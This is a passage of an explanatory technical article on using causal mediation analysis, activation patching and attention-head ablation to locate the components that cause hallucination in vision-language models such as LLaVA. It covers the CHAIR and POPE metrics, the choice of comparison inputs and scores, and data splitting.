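# Causal mediation analysis and head ablation for locating hallucination mechanisms in multimodal transformers

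## Multimodal transformers, hallucination and causal tests of components

A vision-language model (VLM) is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs and answer questions about them. The models sometimes describe things that are not in the photograph, an error called hallucination. Researchers can count these errors from the output alone, but to learn which part of the network causes them, they have to intervene by removing a component or replacing its activity and then measure how the answer changes. Much of this work concerns attention heads, the parallel units that copy information between positions in the input. The concepts behind it come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics used to estimate, for example, how much of a drug's benefit comes from the drug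 itself and how much from the aspirin patients take for the headaches it causes.

### From image to answer

Most VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into vectors, a connector that converts those vectors for the language model, and a language model that generates the response. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, give the dimensions for LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many interpretability studies use as the simple case. The image is padded to a square and enters at 336 by 336 pixels. The vision encoder, a version of CLIP (a network trained on images paired with text), divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and produces one vector per patch. The connector, a two-layer perceptron, maps each vector into the space in which the language model represents words, producing 576 visual tokens. The language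 model, Vicuna, processes these in one sequence with the question's tokens and generates its answer one token at a time.

A visual token corresponds only loosely to its patch, because the encoder has already mixed information across patches. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, asked LLaVA models to name the main object in a picture and found that the answer drew on a sparse subset of the tokens lying over the object, plus a few from the background. InternVL-3.5, a newer model, cuts a large image into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, adds a thumbnail of the whole image, and merges each two-by-two block of visual tokens into one, which leaves 256 per tile. Schaumlöffel and colleagues cap the number of tiles at six in their experiments, so one photograph can become 1,792 visual tokens. Every object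 then appears at two scales, and hiding it from the model requires hiding it in both the tiles and the thumbnail.

Cross-attention is another way to connect the parts. The visual tokens stay outside the language model's input, and dedicated attention layers let the text positions attend to them. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) list cross-attention among the designs of the five models they test in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*.

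Inside the language model, each position in the row carries a vector, and every layer updates that vector by addition. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, write layer $\ell$ as two steps:

$$\hat{Z}^{\ell} = Z^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MHA}^{\ell}(Z^{\ell-1}), \qquad Z^{\ell} = \hat{Z}^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(\hat{Z}^{\ell})$$

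Here $Z$ has one row per position. MHA is the multi-head attention module, which moves information between positions, and MLP is a multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately. The equations omit a normalisation step. Interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

An attention head computes

$$\mathrm{head}_i = A_i V_i, \qquad A_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

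where $Q_i$, $K_i$ and $V_i$ (queries, keys and values) are linear transformations of the stream and $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. The entries of $A_i$ are the attention weights. For each position they are positive and add up to one, and they set how much the head takes from every position it can read, which in these models means the position itself and those before it. The values $V_i$ determine what it takes. The module then joins the outputs of its $H$ heads and multiplies them by an output matrix $W^O$. If one cuts that matrix into blocks, one per head, the same operation becomes a sum:

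$$\mathrm{MHA}(Z) = \sum_{i=1}^{H} A_i V_i W^O_i$$

Each head therefore adds its own term to the stream, and a researcher can delete or replace that term without changing the output of the other heads in the layer. A head can affect the answer directly, through its contribution to the final vector, and indirectly, because later heads and MLPs take the altered sum as input. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 1,024 candidates to test. After the last layer, the model converts the last position's vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit difference, which is the logit of one answer minus that of its competitor, is a common measure of which answer the model favours.

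### Three kinds of error

The word "hallucination" covers several errors in this literature, and a component that matters for one of them may be irrelevant to another.

Object hallucination is naming or affirming an object that is not in the image, and its oldest case is in free captions. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a woman talking on a cell phone, which one captioning model described as a woman "sitting on a bench", although there was no bench and nobody had mentioned one. Rohrbach and colleagues compared such errors with the predictions of two auxiliary models, one given only the image and the other only the preceding words. The captioning models that hallucinated more made errors closer to those of the words-only model. For example, the most likely next word after "a plate of food with broccoli and a" is "fork",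 whether or not the image shows one. Larger language models did not eliminate the problem. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found a hallucinated object in 32.7% of LLaVA's short captions, against 13.0% for OSCAR, a smaller and older model. About half of the hallucinated objects in the vision-language models they examined were among the ten most frequent objects in the image collection.

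A second error is the false "yes" to a question about existence, such as whether there is a chair in the image. The question names the object but asserts nothing about it. The error may come from a general tendency to answer "yes" rather than from anything specific to chairs. Li and colleagues found that the model mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" 96% of the time on a set of questions in which half the objects were present.

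In the third case, called modality conflict, the text of the prompt asserts something the image contradicts. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (2025) divides these conflicts into conflicts over objects (the text refers to a cat but the image shows only a dog), over attributes, and over relationships between objects. It also introduced MMMC, a test set of such conflicts. Jiang and colleagues found that on MMMC's object conflicts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the false premise in 29% of cases and LLaVA-7B in 86%.

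A prompt-induced hallucination is an answer that repeats a false claim from the prompt even though the image contradicts it. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies these hallucinations with a counting task. The experimenters first asked how many objects of a kind were in the image and kept only the images for which the model answered correctly. Then they asked the model to describe a larger number, such as four waterlilies when there were three. With two to four objects, the three VLMs mostly gave the true count but still followed the prompt in about 20–40% of cases. Above four objects, they followed it in up to 80–90% of cases, and one model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. Inability to count is a poor explanation, since the models had already counted the objects in these images correctly. Confidence does seem to matter, because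 the models gave the true count a lower probability in exactly the range where they began to follow the prompt more often.

The same paper gives a practical reason to treat the errors separately. Disabling three to ten attention heads per model reduced the share of answers repeating the false count from 42–64% to 1–10%. Accuracy on plain existence questions did not change in one model and rose by one point in the other two, so the models barely need those heads to decide whether an object is in the picture.

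### CHAIR and POPE

Two measures dominate the field. CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, scores free captions and comes in two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR-I} = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR-S} = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The scoring program checks captions only for 80 object categories from COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it misses invented objects outside those categories. It converts each word of the caption to the singular and uses a list of synonyms to map it to a category, so that "player" counts as a person. It handles compounds separately, so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog. An object counts as present if either the COCO labels or the captions that people wrote for the image include it. Both sources are necessary because annotators outlined dining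 tables but not coffee tables, and people writing captions leave out much of what they see.

The caption with the bench mentions a person, a cell phone and a bench, one of which is false, so its CHAIR-I is 1/3 and its CHAIR-S is 1/1. Another model's caption for the same photograph says that a woman is talking on a cell phone, and both of those objects are real. Over the two captions together, CHAIR-I is 1/5, or 20%, and CHAIR-S is 1/2, or 50%. Lower scores are better. The formulas have not changed, but the captions have become longer. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies the formulas to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, where one false object is enough for CHAIR-S to count the whole description as hallucinated.

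POPE, from Li and colleagues, replaces captions with yes/no questions about whether a named object is in the image. Half of the questions name objects that are present, and the rest name absent objects chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset ("popular"), or from those that most often appear with the objects in the image ("adversarial"). Under adversarial sampling, for example, an image with a dining table but no chair can lead to a question about a chair. The version described in *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses 500 images from each of three datasets, with six questions per image under each sampling rule, for a total of 27,000 questions.

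Suppose a model is asked about three objects that are present in an image and three that are absent, and it answers "yes" to all three present objects and two of the absent ones. Four of its six answers are correct, so its accuracy is 67%. Three of its five "yes" answers are correct (precision 60%), and it missed no object that was present (recall 100%). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 75%. The share of "yes" answers, 83%, shows that the model errs by answering "yes" too often, which accuracy alone does not show. How strongly a change in CHAIR or POPE supports a claim about a mechanism depends on what else the intervention changed.

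### Total, direct and indirect effects

To ask whether a head causes one of these errors is to ask how much of an input's influence on the output passes through that head. Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), gave the question its standard form. In his example a drug causes headaches, patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. Aspirin is then a mediator, a variable through which part of the drug's effect passes. Write $x^*$ for no treatment and $x$ for treatment, $Y$ for recovery, and $Z_x$ for the amount of aspirin a patient would take under treatment $x$. With $E$ for the average over patients:

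$$\mathrm{TE} = E(Y_x) - E(Y_{x^*})$$
$$\mathrm{NDE} = E(Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}) - E(Y_{x^*})$$
$$\mathrm{NIE} = E(Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}) - E(Y_{x^*})$$

The total effect (TE) is the whole change in recovery. The natural direct effect (NDE) is the change if patients get the drug but take the aspirin they would have taken without it. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the change if patients don't get the drug but take the aspirin they would have taken with it. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) traces the decomposition to Robins and Greenland, who called these effects "pure" in 1992.

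Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but not necessarily in other models. For example, suppose a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only together with aspirin. Treatment cures him, so the total effect is 1. The drug without aspirin does nothing, so the direct effect is 0. If aspirin without the drug also does nothing, the indirect effect is 0 as well. Some authors instead measure the indirect effect from the treated side, as $E(Y_x) - E(Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}})$, which always adds up with the direct effect to the total. By this definition the patient's indirect effect is 1, and both values are valid.

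In medicine these quantities are hard to estimate because nobody can observe one patient both with and without the drug, but researchers can run the same neural network under both conditions. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed this out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, where they used the method to study gender bias in language models, with single neurons and attention heads as the mediators. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the indirect effect of a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but set the neuron to the value it had taken with "man".

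Vig and colleagues tested attention heads on longer sentences in which a pronoun had two possible referents. They set a head's attention weights to the values from the sentence with the other pronoun. In the smallest standard GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them. A randomly initialised network did not show this concentration, so it comes from training. Direct and indirect effects also roughly summed to the total effect, which surprised them because the network is nonlinear. That result was observed for gender bias in those models and may not hold elsewhere.

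Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, turned the idea into a procedure they called causal tracing. The model runs three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run it predicts "Seattle". In the corrupted run the experimenters add random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the prediction usually fails. In the third run the noise stays, but they restore one internal vector, at one position and one layer, to its clean value. If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,\,\mathrm{clean}\,h}$ are the probabilities of "Seattle" in the three runs, then

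$$\mathrm{TE} = P - P_*, \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\mathrm{clean}\,h} - P_*$$

Across 1,000 factual statements, the average total effect in GPT-2 XL was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 and the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 points on average. At that position, the MLPs accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall the fact and that attention later carries it to the end of the sentence. The finding has been influential, but *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) recomputed the average indirect effects and found a less stable pattern.

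Causal mediation studies of vision-language models, like earlier work with the method, can differ in which run they start from. Meng and colleagues start from the damaged run and restore a clean value. Jiang and colleagues start from the run with the false prompt and give one head the activity it had on the same image with a neutral question. If the neutral question is the reference, their score is the indirect effect measured from the treated run. When components interact, measuring from the treated run can rank heads differently than measuring from the reference run.

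### Attention weights, ablation and patching

Before such experiments became common, researchers usually looked for important heads by checking where each head directed its attention. An invented example shows why this can fail. A picture contains a dog. The neutral prompt is "Describe the animal in the image" and the false one is "Describe the cat in the image". The three nodes are the prompt, one attention head, and the answer, which we measure as the logit of "cat" minus the logit of "dog". One path runs from the prompt through the head to the answer, and another runs straight from the prompt to the answer, representing the rest of the network. The answer score is −2 with the neutral prompt and +1 with the false one, so the total effect is 3.

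Under the false prompt the head puts 0.9 of its attention on the word "cat", which makes it look like the culprit. But suppose it treats any noun for an animal alike and adds 1 to the score in both runs. Give it its false-prompt output while the model reads the neutral prompt, and the score stays at −2. The indirect effect is zero, and all 3 points travel by the other arrow. Another head with a weight of 0.05 on "cat" might carry most of them, if the values it copies point strongly towards that answer. The weight is one factor in the head's output, and the output still has to make a difference further on. (Vig and colleagues also worked with attention weights, but they changed the weights and measured the result.)

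Kim and colleagues estimated how much each attention head in VLMs contributed to naming the main object in an image and compared the estimates with the attention each head paid to the visual tokens. In LLaVA-1.5-7B they found no significant correlation, and heads in the early layers paid high attention to the image but contributed little. For individual visual tokens, attention and contribution had a correlation of 0.70. Attention weights therefore give some indication of which parts of an image matter, but much less of which heads do.

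Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average, whereas activation patching replaces it with the value the same component had on a different input. Papers often call both procedures causal mediation analysis, but an ablation score is not automatically an indirect effect. In the dog picture example, setting the head to zero under the false prompt lowers the score from 1 to 0. This looks like a third of the total effect, but the head transmits none of the difference between the prompts. Pearl made the same point about his patients. Eliminating the headaches that the drug causes is a different intervention from eliminating all headaches, because people also get headaches for other reasons.

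Yang and colleagues, for example, describe their study of LLaVA-7B as causal mediation analysis, but they use no second input. They set one component at a time to zero and record how far the probability of each hallucinated word drops, given the same image, request and preceding text. This drop measures how much the word depends on the component's presence, but it does not identify which feature of the image or request affected the word through that component.

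## Choosing the error, the comparison inputs and the score

A head's score depends on choices the researcher makes before intervening on any component, including which error to study. The error limits which comparisons and scores are possible. A false "yes" to a question about a chair occurs at a single token and can be scored against "no", just as the answer "cat" to a picture of a dog can be scored against "dog". A false object in a long caption can occur anywhere, and many other nouns could have appeared instead.

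### Comparison inputs

The simplest design, used by Yang and colleagues, scores a hallucinated word in the model's own caption and has no second input. Replaying the caption up to that word holds the earlier text fixed, so differences in that text cannot explain a change in the score. However, this also leaves out any effect the component had on the earlier words, which may have made the false object likely. The design will also give a high score to a head that is needed for producing any noun. Scoring the real objects in the same captions would show whether the head matters more for the false ones.

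A second design keeps the image and changes the prompt, as Jiang and colleagues did. This traces the effect of the false premise, so it misses heads that pass on the same visual evidence in both runs. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses this design with pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a blue strawberry. One prompt directs the model to the image and the other to what it already knows. The paper patches in both directions, but only at the last position, where the model produces its answer. This avoids having to match the other positions, which have no natural pairing when the prompts differ in length.

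The reference prompt can be neutral or true, and the choice changes what the total effect measures. In the invented example of the dog picture, the logit of "cat" minus that of "dog" was −2 under the neutral prompt and +1 under the false one. If the true prompt "Describe the dog in the image" gave −5, the total effect would be 6 instead of 3, and half of it would come from the word "dog" lowering the difference in the reference run. A neutral prompt is therefore the better reference for measuring the effect of a false claim.

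The third design keeps the prompt the same and changes the image, so the comparison traces visual information. It can miss a head that causes a modality conflict, because a head that copies "cat" from the prompt may do so whatever the image shows.

Older work on text shows that results can depend heavily on which part of the input researchers change. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the heads responsible, including three that copy the right name into the answer. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", they missed most of those three heads. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary", almost every technique they tried found all three. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024),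 in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore advise researchers to test a range of altered prompts.

The answer format matters too. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-4B the same question about two images and moved activations from one run to the other. When the model had to name an object freely, patching the question's tokens had no effect at any layer. When the prompt listed the allowed answers, the same tokens carried much of the information, although accuracy barely changed. A component found with multiple-choice questions may therefore play no part when the model answers freely.

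### Noise, swapped images and edited objects

Gaussian noise is the easiest way to change an image, since it needs no second picture and works with any model. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added it to all visual tokens at three times the standard deviation of the clean ones, which reduced accuracy to chance. Such noise has nine times the variance of the signal, so it makes up nine tenths of the variance in a corrupted token. No photograph produces such vectors and none appeared in the language model's training, so its heads may respond in ways that they never would to a real image. Restoring one component does not solve this, because the noise still reaches the later layers by every other route.

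Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in GPT-2 small. They corrupted the second "John" either with noise or by replacing it with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. On the original sentences, the name-copying heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After the replacement, these heads showed the same pattern with the names swapped. Under noise, they split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally steer the name-copying heads away from the wrong name. This recovered the whole logit difference after a replacement but only about half of it after noise.

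The two methods also identified different sets of heads for any given score. On factual statements in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as the peak with replaced names, which weakens the best-known result of causal tracing. In some arithmetic tasks, however, replacement gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that findings from noise are illusory. They recommend replacement where a suitable pair exists and noise otherwise.

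Corrupting inputs or blocking attention can also give misleading results in vision-language models. Salazar and colleagues found that when these interventions disrupted the direct route from image to answer, the models could still perform the task by sending the information through the question's tokens. The experiment then measures a fallback route that the model may not use on ordinary images.

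Using a second photograph as the comparison input avoids unnatural inputs. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) introduced NOTICE, a procedure that uses pairs of real images differing in one labelled property, such as a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass. The question lists both answers as options, and patching copies activity from the run on the clean image into the run on the other image. They used three datasets, covering objects and actions, the states of objects, and facial expressions. From each, they took 500 questions that BLIP, an older model with cross-attention, had answered correctly, and the correct option came first in half of them. To change the text, they replaced both answer options with wrong ones of the same token length.

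In BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B, image pairs highlighted MLPs in the middle layers, while noise highlighted only the last layer. Golovanevsky and colleagues count this in favour of pairs, partly because earlier studies of language models had stressed the middle layers. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the main study they cite, by Meng and colleagues, used noise. A second set of pairs provides better support. Golovanevsky and colleagues made these by repainting part of each image with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the resulting patterns closely resembled those from real photographs.

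NOTICE also shows that the result can depend on which position is patched. Restoring LLaVA's heads at the correct answer option in the question changed the logit difference by at most 0.016 on average, while restoring them at the marker that opens the model's turn changed it by up to 0.4.

In real pairs, the background differs as well as the object. Golovanevsky and colleagues reply that vision encoders recognise objects reliably in different contexts. This does little to resolve the problem for a study of hallucination, because context is one of the suspected causes. Models tend to invent objects that usually accompany the ones in the picture, and a pair that changes both object and background cannot separate their effects. Mirror images work well for left and right, and Salazar and colleagues used them for questions about position, but they do not help with questions about whether an object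 is present.

Editing the object in an image leaves its surroundings unchanged. *V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) applied this method to 12,647 yes/no questions about attributes, objects and relations from GQA, a large collection of questions about images. GPT-4o proposed a change to each question, for example from a wooden chair to a metal one. A segmentation tool then outlined the relevant region, and an image editor repainted it. Wang and colleagues inspected the results and discarded about 10% because the edit had failed or had altered something else.

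They also compared CLIP's features for the original and altered images. On questions about colour, the cosine similarity was 0.92 for their edits, 0.69 for images redrawn by a diffusion model and 0.60 for masking. For noise, it ranged from 0.88 at the weakest setting to 0.34 at the strongest. The edits disturb the image less than most alternatives. Similarity is an incomplete test, though, because a failed edit that changed nothing would score 1.

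Patching between these images suggested that LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, a model with cross-attention, connect objects with the question in roughly layers 5 to 10, and attributes and relations in layers 9 to 15. At the last position, attention had its largest effect at layer 16 in LLaVA and layer 13 in InstructBLIP, and the MLPs had theirs later, at layers 18 and 23 respectively.

For V-SEAM's better-known results, which concern individual heads, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measured the probability of the correct answer. A head is "positive" if this replacement lowers the probability on questions the model gets right, and "negative" if it raises the probability on questions the model gets wrong. This ablation uses no second input, such as an edited image, so the head scores do not benefit from the precision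 of V-SEAM's edits.

Removing ten negative heads raised LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.7% to 88.5%, removing ten positive heads lowered it to 82.3%, and removing ten random heads left it at 84.6%. Amplifying the positive heads and weakening the negative ones raised LLaVA's accuracy to 89.5% and InstructBLIP's from 87.0% to 91.7%. The positive heads mostly differed between attributes, objects and relations, but three of LLaVA's negative heads, in its last three layers, appeared in all three categories.

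The gains on POPE were smaller. With the heads and scaling factors found on GQA, LLaVA's accuracy on the adversarial questions rose from 83.5% to 84.3% and its recall from 76.7% to 79.5%. Because half of POPE's questions name absent objects, these figures imply that the rate of false "yes" answers also rose, from about 9.7% to 10.9%. The same calculation gives a rise from 5.1% to 6.6% on the questions about popular objects. LLaVA became more accurate because it recognised more real objects, even though it hallucinated slightly more often.

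Two newer datasets fit hallucination more closely. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) replaces an object in the image with one that rarely appears in that kind of scene, so the surroundings still suggest the removed object. It contains 9,700 image-question pairs, including the originals. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026) introduces OHC-25K, about 25,000 COCO images edited to contradict their captions. The paper feeds a model the same caption with the original and the edited image and compares the internal representations. This setup would also suit patching.

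### Which pairs to keep

Researchers rarely use every pair, and their filters can remove the error they meant to study. Salazar and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model answered correctly for both images. That is sensible for tracing normal vision, but it excludes every hallucination. Wang and colleagues required the model to give the original answer on the clean image and a different one after the edit. If the edit turns a wooden chair into a metal one, the new answer is correct, so most of these pairs also show correct perception.

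A study of hallucination also needs images on which the model makes errors. Strict filters also select for easy questions. Under NOTICE's exact-match rule, BLIP correctly answered only 16.1% of the questions about objects and actions, so the heads found on those it answered correctly account for a small part of its behaviour.

### Scores

Common scores are the probability of an answer, the logarithm of that probability, the logit difference between two answers, and the share of answers that are hallucinated. Different scores can lead to different conclusions about the same intervention. Suppose a model is given the picture of the dog with the false prompt, and its only possible answers are "cat", "dog" and "animal". The table gives the logits before and after patching each of two invented heads.

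| | Logits: cat, dog, animal | Probability of "cat" | Log-probability of "cat" | Logit difference, cat − dog | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | −0.41 | 1 | cat |
| Head A patched | 2, 1, 3 | 0.24 | −1.41 | 1 | animal |
| Head B patched | 2, 2.5, 0 | 0.36 | −1.02 | −0.5 | dog |

Head A ranks first by probability or log-probability, but ablating it has no effect on the logit difference, so head B ranks first by that measure. The two heads tie on the rate of hallucinated answers, since ablating either one removes "cat". The logit difference is the better guide for studying how the model chooses between the prompt and the image, because ablating head A only makes the answer vaguer. Someone who wants fewer false captions may care about both heads.

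More seriously, probability can miss heads that work against the correct answer. Two heads in GPT-2 small are known to do this when the model predicts a name. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower that average by more than 0.03. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a negative effect meant −0.027 or lower. One of the two heads had an effect of −0.022 and was missed, although it was detected using the logit difference. The same problem arises when a vision-language model strongly follows a false prompt, because the true answer's probability is already close to zero and heads that lower it further have little measurable effect. Log-probability has no lower limit, so it can still fall substantially in these cases.

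The choice of score also affected where the effect appeared to be concentrated. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the last token of a statement's subject by the total at the subject's middle tokens. With replaced names, this ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. They prefer the logit difference, which also cancels out the contribution of heads that raise every plausible answer equally.

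Researchers often divide the effect of a patch by the total effect, so that 0 means no change and 1 means that one component reproduces the whole difference:

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{patched}} - S_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{reference}} - S_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $S$ is the chosen score and "reference" is the run that supplies the activity. The ratio becomes unstable when the two runs barely differ. Salazar and colleagues, who use probability as the score, limit the ratio to values between 0 and 1. This limit is harmless when studying where information travels, but it would hide effects in the opposite direction in a search for resisting heads.

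The rate of hallucinated answers is closest to what users experience, but it changes only when an answer flips. A head that lowers the logit difference by 0.5 on every image has no effect on the rate if the false answer always leads by more than 0.5. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* scores a component by the share of examples in which patching it flips the answer. This score is easy to interpret but probably too coarse for ranking a thousand heads with small individual effects. A reasonable compromise is to screen heads with the logit difference and report the hallucination rate for the final selection.

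### Long answers, synonyms and missing labels

Most screens use one-token answers, where the difference in log-probability equals the logit difference. For longer answers, the researcher adds up the log-probability of each token given the tokens before it. Raw logits should not be added across positions, because each position has its own arbitrary zero point. Longer answers tend to get lower totals, so the two competing answers should have the same number of tokens where possible. If both start with the same token, as "traffic light" and "traffic cone" do, that token cannot distinguish them, so the researcher can supply "traffic" and score the next token.

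Synonyms cause a less obvious error. A model might give "sofa" and "couch" a probability of 0.3 each when the image contains no sofa. A head that moves 0.2 from "sofa" to "couch" then seems to reduce hallucination if the score covers only "sofa". Adding the probabilities of all accepted names before taking the logarithm fixes this, and the same applies to "Yes" and "yes". Generated answers need a judge instead. Jiang and colleagues used one language model to decide whether an answer followed the false premise and a second to check it. The two models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

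Incomplete image labels are harder to repair. If the annotators overlooked a cup, a correct mention of it counts as a hallucination, and the screen may select heads that help the model recognize cups. The missing label can also turn a correct "yes" into an error on a benchmark built from those labels. Checking a sample of the supposed hallucinations by hand shows how common such mistakes are. Edited images reduce the problem because the researcher knows which object was removed, if someone has checked the edit.

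### Discovery, tuning and testing

Ranking 1,024 heads will always produce a top ten, even if none has a real effect. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 23 heads would lie more than two standard deviations above the mean by chance. Golovanevsky and colleagues guard against this by requiring a head to pass that threshold across tasks. The more general protection is to use separate data for finding the heads, choosing settings such as how many to remove, and measuring the result. Jiang and colleagues found their heads using 256 samples outside their validation and test sets. Liu and colleagues used 1,000 questions to find heads, 100 to choose the settings and 400 for the final evaluation.

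V-SEAM is less strict, since its main accuracy figures come from the same questions used to choose the heads. Overfitting to individual questions probably explains little of the gain, because LLaVA's average accuracy still rose from 83.6% to 88.4% when Wang and colleagues chose the heads from a random 20% of the data and tested on all of it. The much smaller gain on POPE suggests that the heads depend more on the type of question than on the individual questions, and a random split of one dataset cannot reveal that dependence.

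The data should also be split by image. POPE has several questions about each photograph, so dividing the questions at random puts the same photographs in both the tuning and test sets. For the same reason, an original image and its edited version belong in the same set. A researcher who tries several kinds of corruption or several scores should choose among them without using the test data, because that choice is also part of tuning.

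The table matches common questions to a design.

| Question | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Which components does an invented word in a caption depend on? | No second input: replay the caption and remove one component | Log-probability of the word, with real objects as a control |
| Which components carry a false claim from the prompt to the answer? | Same image, neutral and false prompts | Logit difference between the false and true answers |
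| Which components carry the evidence that an object is present? | Same question, with the object edited out | Logit difference between "yes" and "no" |
| Which components carry visual information of any kind? | Same question with another image, or with noise if no pair exists | Logit difference |
| Does changing the components reduce hallucination? | Unaltered test inputs, with and without the intervention | Rate of hallucinated answers, plus recall for real objects |

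## Removing heads one at a time

The most direct way to test whether an invented word depends on an attention head is to disable the head and see whether the word becomes less likely. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel and colleagues removed the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer for reading text, one at a time and found that most contributed little, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). Yang and colleagues applied the same procedure to the 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B and then based two treatments for hallucination on the results.

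### The procedure

For one hallucinated word in a caption, the screen works as follows:

1. Run the model on the image, the prompt and the caption up to that word, and record the word's probability.
2. Disable one head by overwriting its output.
3. Run the model again on exactly the same input.
4. Subtract the new probability from the old one.
5. Repeat this for every hallucinated word in the sample and average the differences.
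6. Restore the head, do the same for all the others, and rank them.

On this measure, a head with a positive average is a driving head, because it made the false words more likely, and a head with a negative average is a resisting head.

Removing each head in turn from a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads takes $L \times H$ evaluations. Because the caption's text is fixed, one run gives the probability of every word in it, so a longer caption adds little computation. Screening 1,024 heads on 1,500 captions therefore takes about 1.5 million runs, plus 1,500 with the model intact.

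The researcher also has to choose the token positions at which to disable the head. Disabling it at every position tests everything the head does, including any processing of the image and prompt before the caption begins. A narrower test disables it only at the position that produces the word, which leaves the computation at other positions unchanged.

### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

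Later layers always receive some value from a head, so researchers remove a head by replacing its output with another value. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no null value for this purpose. Researchers usually use zero, the head's average output, or its output on a different input.

Zero ablation needs no other data, which makes it the easiest to run. Its weakness is that zero may not mean "no signal" to the rest of the network. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, note that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and they found zero ablation noisy in practice. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) expresses the problem by splitting a head's output on input $x$ into its average and a deviation:

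$$a_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation writes $\mu_h$ in place of the output, so it removes only the part that varies between inputs.

Suppose a head adds 1.5 to the logit of "chair" for photographs of kitchens and 0.5 for photographs of streets, and the sample contains equal numbers of each. The head's average contribution is then 1. On a kitchen photograph, zero ablation lowers the logit by 1.5, while mean ablation lowers it by only 0.5 because it keeps the average contribution of 1.

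Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a head's output. This is an advantage in most studies of language models, since the constant part often has nothing to do with the task, but it may be a drawback for studying object hallucination. Li and colleagues found that the objects models invent are often common ones, and a head that always favours common objects could help cause these errors. Mean ablation could miss that head because it leaves the constant preference in place, while zero ablation would detect it.

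The result of mean ablation also depends on which inputs the researcher averages over. Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied the same kind of sentence as Zhang and Nanda, in which two people are named and one then gives something to the other. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because the original sentences all repeat a name and their average would have preserved that fact. They also averaged within each sentence template, so that each position always had the same grammatical role. Captions have no templates, so the tenth word may be a noun in one and a preposition in another. Averaging over positions immediately before an object's name would be a reasonable substitute.

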